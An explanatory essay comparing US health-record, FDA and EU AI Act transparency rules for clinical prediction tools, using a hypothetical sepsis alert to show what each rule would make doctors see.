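Developers decide most of what an AI report contains, but American and European regulators have also made rules about it. Those rules could cover sepsis alerts, for example. Some hospitals use this software to monitor patients' records and warn a doctor when the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks high.

Suppose an infection alert appears for a woman the day after a hip operation because her white blood cell count is high. A high count is a common sign of infection, but steroids can also raise it, and her anaesthetist gave her one to prevent nausea. A doctor who knew that the count had triggered the alert could work out that it was wrong.

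Some documents describe an AI system once, for example by stating its purpose and its average accuracy. Others describe each recommendation separately, and only these would mention the woman's white cell count. This is how the main rules stood in early December 2026:

| | US health records rule (HTI-1) | US guidance on decision support software | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2025, ends 28 December 2026 | Current version dated 29 January 2026, not binding | Adopted, but high-risk systems need not comply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
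| Who writes the information | The company that supplies the record software | The tool's developer | The AI system's provider |
| Intended reader | Users of the record software | The health professional using the tool | The hospital, and the staff who oversee the system |
| What it describes | The system | The system and each recommendation | Mainly the system |

### A label for prediction tools

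ONC, the federal office that runs a certification programme for electronic health record software, published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) presents the requirement as a response to hospitals' need for more information to evaluate AI-based prediction tools.

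Under HTI-1, certified software that includes a prediction tool must come with 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, lists what they cover, including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and its performance. The company that supplies the tool as part of its certified product must provide this information, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*.

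The description must be in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users can reach it "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A company can therefore comply by providing a link, even if nobody clicks it. The 31 entries are also the same for every patient, so the woman's doctor could learn which patients the developer had tested the tool on, but not why it had flagged her.

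ONC proposed dropping the label in December 2025, as part of a set of changes known as HTI-5. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed only 14. The rule still ended the label requirement, along with a duty on developers to manage the risks of their prediction tools.

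The rule was published on 28 October 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on it, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, so the label remains compulsory for about three more weeks.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports health professionals' decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or patterns such as a heart tracing, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

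The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Developers who want the exemption have a reason to disclose how their tools work. The FDA recommends that they describe the intended patients, the required data, and how they developed and tested the algorithm, all of which is information about the system as a whole rather than about each recommendation.

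The FDA also recommends that the output for each patient include the relevant facts about that patient and flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up options for a patient with lung disease based on how far the patient walks each day. The software shows the average number of steps, the date of the measurement and the number of days without data. A dosing system that followed this example would show the pneumonia patient's weight and the date it was measured. The FDA advises putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overwhelming the reader.

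In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion. Its developer has stated its purpose, intended patients and overall performance on a large dataset. But the doctor can't see which facts from the patient's record the software considered or which mattered most. The developer has also left out details of the data, such as whether the test cases were separate from the training cases. The FDA would regulate this software as a device.

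The 2026 revision relaxed some other parts of the guidance. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the agency removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the third criterion. One reference remained, perhaps by oversight, and the FDA deleted it later in January.

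Software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure, so it lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. This seems sensible, but it means that the advice on showing patient data to earn the exemption does not apply to the alarm. The alarm's developer must instead meet the requirements for devices, which the guidance does not cover.

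### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions to the organisation that uses the system, covering, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the data it needs. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness alone may not help much, since repeated warnings did not protect the participants in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

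The instructions for use describe the system once, rather than with each recommendation. Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and a regulator could take this to mean that each sepsis alert needs an explanation. But neither article specifies fields that every recommendation must contain.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published amendments that postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

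The new compliance dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by EU safety laws. The later date probably applies to a sepsis alert, because the EU generally regulates such software as a medical device.

### One sepsis alert under each rule

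The American health records rule and the FDA's guidance can apply to the same tool. The table shows what each would add to the alert on the doctor's screen.

| Rule | What the doctor would see | Would it show the white cell count as the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | The alert, with the tool's label on the screen or behind a link | Not required |
| HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | The alert, with a label only if the developer keeps it or the hospital's contract requires it | Not required |
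| FDA, sepsis alert regulated as a device | The alert, with directions for use available | The guidance does not specify |
| FDA, a less urgent tool that meets the fourth criterion | The recommendation, the patient data behind it and a note of anything missing | Yes, if the developer follows the guidance |
| EU AI Act, probably from August 2028 | The alert and a way to override it, with instructions for use at the hospital | Possibly, depending on how regulators interpret Article 13 |

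A description of the system is the same for every alert, so on its own it cannot help a doctor tell a right alert from a wrong one. It can only make her more or less sceptical of all of them. Suppose 80 of every 100 alerts are wrong, and a doctor dismisses 40 of those along with 2 of the 20 right ones. After reading in the description that most alerts are wrong, she might dismiss 60 of the wrong ones but also 5 of the right ones, and three more patients with sepsis would wait for treatment. If each alert showed its trigger, she could dismiss those with a harmless explanation and take the rest as seriously as before.

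A label can help with a particular patient if it lists a specific weakness. If it includes the fact that the developer never tested the tool on patients taking steroids, a doctor who knows the woman takes one could realize that the tool may be unreliable for her. But the doctor would have to open the label, or remember it, at the right moment. Software that checked each patient's drug record and showed the warning only when it applied would be more reliable.

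Descriptions of the system are more useful before anyone switches it on. If a hospital committee learns that 80 of 100 alerts are wrong, it can reject the system or raise the risk threshold for alerts. Either choice means fewer wrong alerts reach doctors, whereas information about each alert helps doctors catch the wrong ones that remain.

### Whether anyone reads the label

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified ending the requirement by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Reed Smith adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but that figure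 doesn't show how much this requirement cost.

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that the label was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Some commenters replied to ONC that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor these tools.

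The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the label to the nutrition information on food. The comparison suits readers who are choosing a product. Nutrition information helps a shopper pick a brand of milk but doesn't show whether a particular carton has spoiled. HTI-1 also served readers who were choosing products. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required certified software to let "a limited set of identified users" decide which tools to activate.

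If the commenters are right, low use by clinicians is a poor reason to abolish the label. But its defenders also need to show that hospital committees read it and made better choices as a result. Nonalgorithmic gives no usage figures for either group. ONC's claim about clinicians is plausible, because doctors in the eye-tracking study by Brown and colleagues skimmed even laboratory results. Record software could measure use by logging each time someone opened a label.

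Such a count would not show whether reading the label improved decisions. To test that, researchers could give hospital committees the documents for a tool with a known flaw, such as training data that included no surgical patients, and count how many committees noticed the flaw. Without such a test, regulators can confirm only that a document exists, much as Ontario could collect checklist figures without knowing what happened in the operating room.

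ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety is stronger for a sepsis alarm, which the FDA considers a device, than for less urgent tools. A tool that meets all four criteria for exemption is not regulated as a device, and the guidance on describing it is not binding. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review.

Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large supplier. Developers may also keep some labels because they have already written them, much as long notes outlasted Medicare's documentation rules. But a label could mislead a committee if the developer updates the tool without updating the label.

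Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which alerts their doctors override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It cites records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been passing uncertain requests to a person, so those cases were not necessarily mistakes.

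Unlike a model card, records of this kind describe actual decisions. A hospital could compare its overridden sepsis alerts with the patients' final diagnoses to estimate how many wrong alerts its doctors caught and how many correct ones they dismissed.
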